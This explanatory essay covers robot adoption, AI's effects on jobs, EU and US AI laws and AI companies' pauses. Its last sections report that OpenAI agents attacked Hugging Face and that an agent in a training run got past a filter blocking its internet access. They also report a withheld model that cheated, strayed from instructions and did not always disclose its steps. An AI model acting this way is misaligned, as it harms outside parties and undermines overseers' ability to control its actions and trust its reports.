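Most humanoid robots go to entertainment, data collection or research, but this is not true of robots in general. The Hindustan Times applies the claim to "robot shipments", although its source, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), counted only humanoids, about 22,000 of them. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to data production and research, 19% to guiding people in public places, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics.

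Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous than humanoids, and almost all of them do productive work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, bringing the total in use to 5 million. Counterpoint's percentages imply that manufacturing and logistics received about 3,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, roughly the number of industrial robots that factories install in two or three days.

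The number of industrial robots in use has more than doubled in seven years, which is fast for heavy machinery but much slower than the spread of chatbots. The pace also varies by country. In 2025, installations rose by 20% in China but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Robots did not become less capable in Japan that year, so the pace of adoption must also depend on factors such as investment and demand.

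Counts of humanoids disagree because nobody has settled what belongs in the category.

| Organisation | Period | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | About 7,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |

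ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares the three counts for 2026. El Diario Web explains that Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels, a practice that helps its rival AgiBot. The International Federation of Robotics includes wheeled robots, but the 7,000 humanoids in its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) are all full-size models over 140 centimetres tall, which leaves out smaller models that sell well. The total also excludes consumer and military robots, according to Sterling's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), so it doesn't show how many robot soldiers exist.

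Analysts also disagree about what humanoids do. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global's estimate that more than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, which seems to contradict Counterpoint. The two firms may classify entertainment differently. If it counts as a commercial use, Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guidance, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3%, though the match could be a coincidence.

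Factories have had time to prepare for humanoids because they have bought so few. Carmakers run pilots with at most a few dozen robots each, the federation's secretary general told Sterling. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, one model moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. The plant made small adaptations when the robots were introduced, rather than decades later. BMW's account of the pilot describes extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage, Market Business News reports.

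Household robots are at an earlier stage. The company 1X is taking pre-orders for a $20,000 robot called NEO. Owners can arrange for a remote expert to supervise chores the robot hasn't learned. Another company, Figure, says its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. A family that waits until such robots work better is not failing to keep up with technology. Privacy rules are more urgent, because a remote expert may see inside the home from the day the robot arrives.

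American regulators have restricted some robots before many people own one. TechRepublic reports that new foreign-made advanced robots generally can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale, although conditional approvals are possible. This shows that a government can regulate a technology before it is widely used, but the restriction is based on where a robot is made and does little to determine how safely American-made robots must behave.

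### More code, fewer beginners

AI has changed programming more than most office work. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose in October 2026. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

At the largest increase, a developer who did 2.8 times as much coding and released 1.3 times as much software would be doing more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra coding could be useful work that doesn't lead to a new release, such as repairing old programs, and some could be waiting for people to test and review it. Review slows the gains from AI, but it also protects users from code that nobody understands, so a company that skipped it to keep up with AI would have adapted badly.

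The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to other jobs, even after the economists accounted for changes affecting whole firms. Older workers in the same jobs fared much better. The August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

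A gap like this can open without anyone losing a job if firms stop hiring beginners. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that among small firms responding to AI, deciding against a new hire was about four times as common as laying someone off. Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired, so they will understate the effect on people leaving college.

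The gap may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have hurt young programmers' job prospects even without AI. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for problems that affect the whole firm, but not for a decision to cut back on junior programmers in particular.

Broader studies have found much less disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale University (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Both studies used data from before the AI agents of 2026, so they can't rule out later effects.

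These findings are compatible with the Stanford results. If young people in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would lower total employment by less than 0.4%. A change that small is easy to miss in national data, even though graduates looking for a first job would clearly notice the fall.

Employer surveys differ widely on whether AI creates jobs. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026), a summary of a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that 47% of small firms say AI is creating jobs. Among the AI users in Goldman's survey, only 5% had added positions because of it, 6% had cut staff and 84% reported no change. Goldman's question is more useful because it covers each firm's own workforce, while the Chamber's 47% may include owners who think AI creates jobs elsewhere.

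Firms seem to be trying to train their employees. According to the Chamber, 95% of small businesses using AI are working to improve their employees' skills, though only 47% provide on-the-job training. Training employees doesn't help people the firm hasn't hired, who have the clearest losses in the Stanford data.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how industrial robots affected American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Employment and wages fell more in areas whose industries were more suited to robots. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of local business conditions, they predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

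Robots spread gradually, by about one per thousand American workers between 1993 and 2007, but people were still left worse off. Slow adoption therefore doesn't guarantee that workers adapt. A factory worker in his fifties may be unable to move to another city or learn another trade, even if his town has had years of notice.

Germany used more robots per worker than the United States, but Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs there made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Existing workers often kept their jobs by taking on new tasks in the same plant. Most of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour force, much as the Stanford economists found for AI. How much damage similar machines did depended on a country's institutions, as it had with workmen's compensation a century earlier.

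### Seven years for a European law

The European Union's AI Act was the first broad law on AI from a major government, and its history can be dated precisely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Its bans on certain uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
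| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| December 2027 | New deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | New deadline for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The first high-risk duties will therefore apply six years and seven months after the proposal, and the last more than seven years after it. ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models that were missing from the original proposal. This is good evidence for the pacing problem, since a central part of the technology appeared while lawmakers were still writing the law, but it also shows that they could respond before they finished.

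The postponement is harder to blame on the speed of AI. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. European institutions took eight months to approve the delay, compared with more than three years to pass the Act.

The delay was partly because technical standards for compliance were late and several governments had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Lawmakers could have kept the deadline and told regulators to be lenient at first, but they postponed it after companies complained about the cost and uncertainty. In the same amendment, lawmakers moved quickly on a harm they agreed was urgent by banning AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2026.

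The choice affects people differently depending on whether they can refuse the technology. A hospital can put off buying a diagnostic system until the rules are clear, but a job applicant can't stop an employer from sorting applications with AI. European data protection and discrimination laws still cover the applicant, but the software's maker has another sixteen months to meet the Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight.

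American states moved faster with narrower laws. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. The states were faster partly because their laws apply to a handful of companies, while the European Act has to define duties for uses as varied as exam marking and lifts.

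The federal government responded even faster to the events of summer 2026. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

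The government brought six rival companies together in ten weeks, so it isn't too slow to respond to AI. It may have preferred a voluntary accord because binding rules could slow American companies, or because Congress would have needed much longer to agree on them. The accord protects the public only as long as the companies keep to it, and a company under pressure from a competitor is most likely to stop.

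### Pauses within weeks

AI companies can respond faster than any legislature because they can stop a training run. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. On 18 August it announced that, for two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

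OpenAI's next response took days. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on nearly all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

Teller suggests that society needs ten to fifteen years to respond to a new technology, but a laboratory can clearly respond faster. OpenAI changed its practices quickly without fixing the problem, and the September escape came only 23 days after the company had restarted its largest run. The speed of a response is therefore a poor measure of whether a company has kept up.

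OpenAI also withheld a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) reports that the company called off the release because the model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to cheat and didn't always disclose the steps it had taken. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as advanced, followed instructions better and was a fifth of the price. Because it had a substitute ready, OpenAI lost much less by withholding Astra than a company with only one model to sell would have.

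That decision protected customers but did less for outsiders like Hugging Face, because a company can keep testing a model it has decided not to sell. The wider pause in September addressed the danger to outsiders more directly. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company with the most to gain from resuming will decide when to do it.
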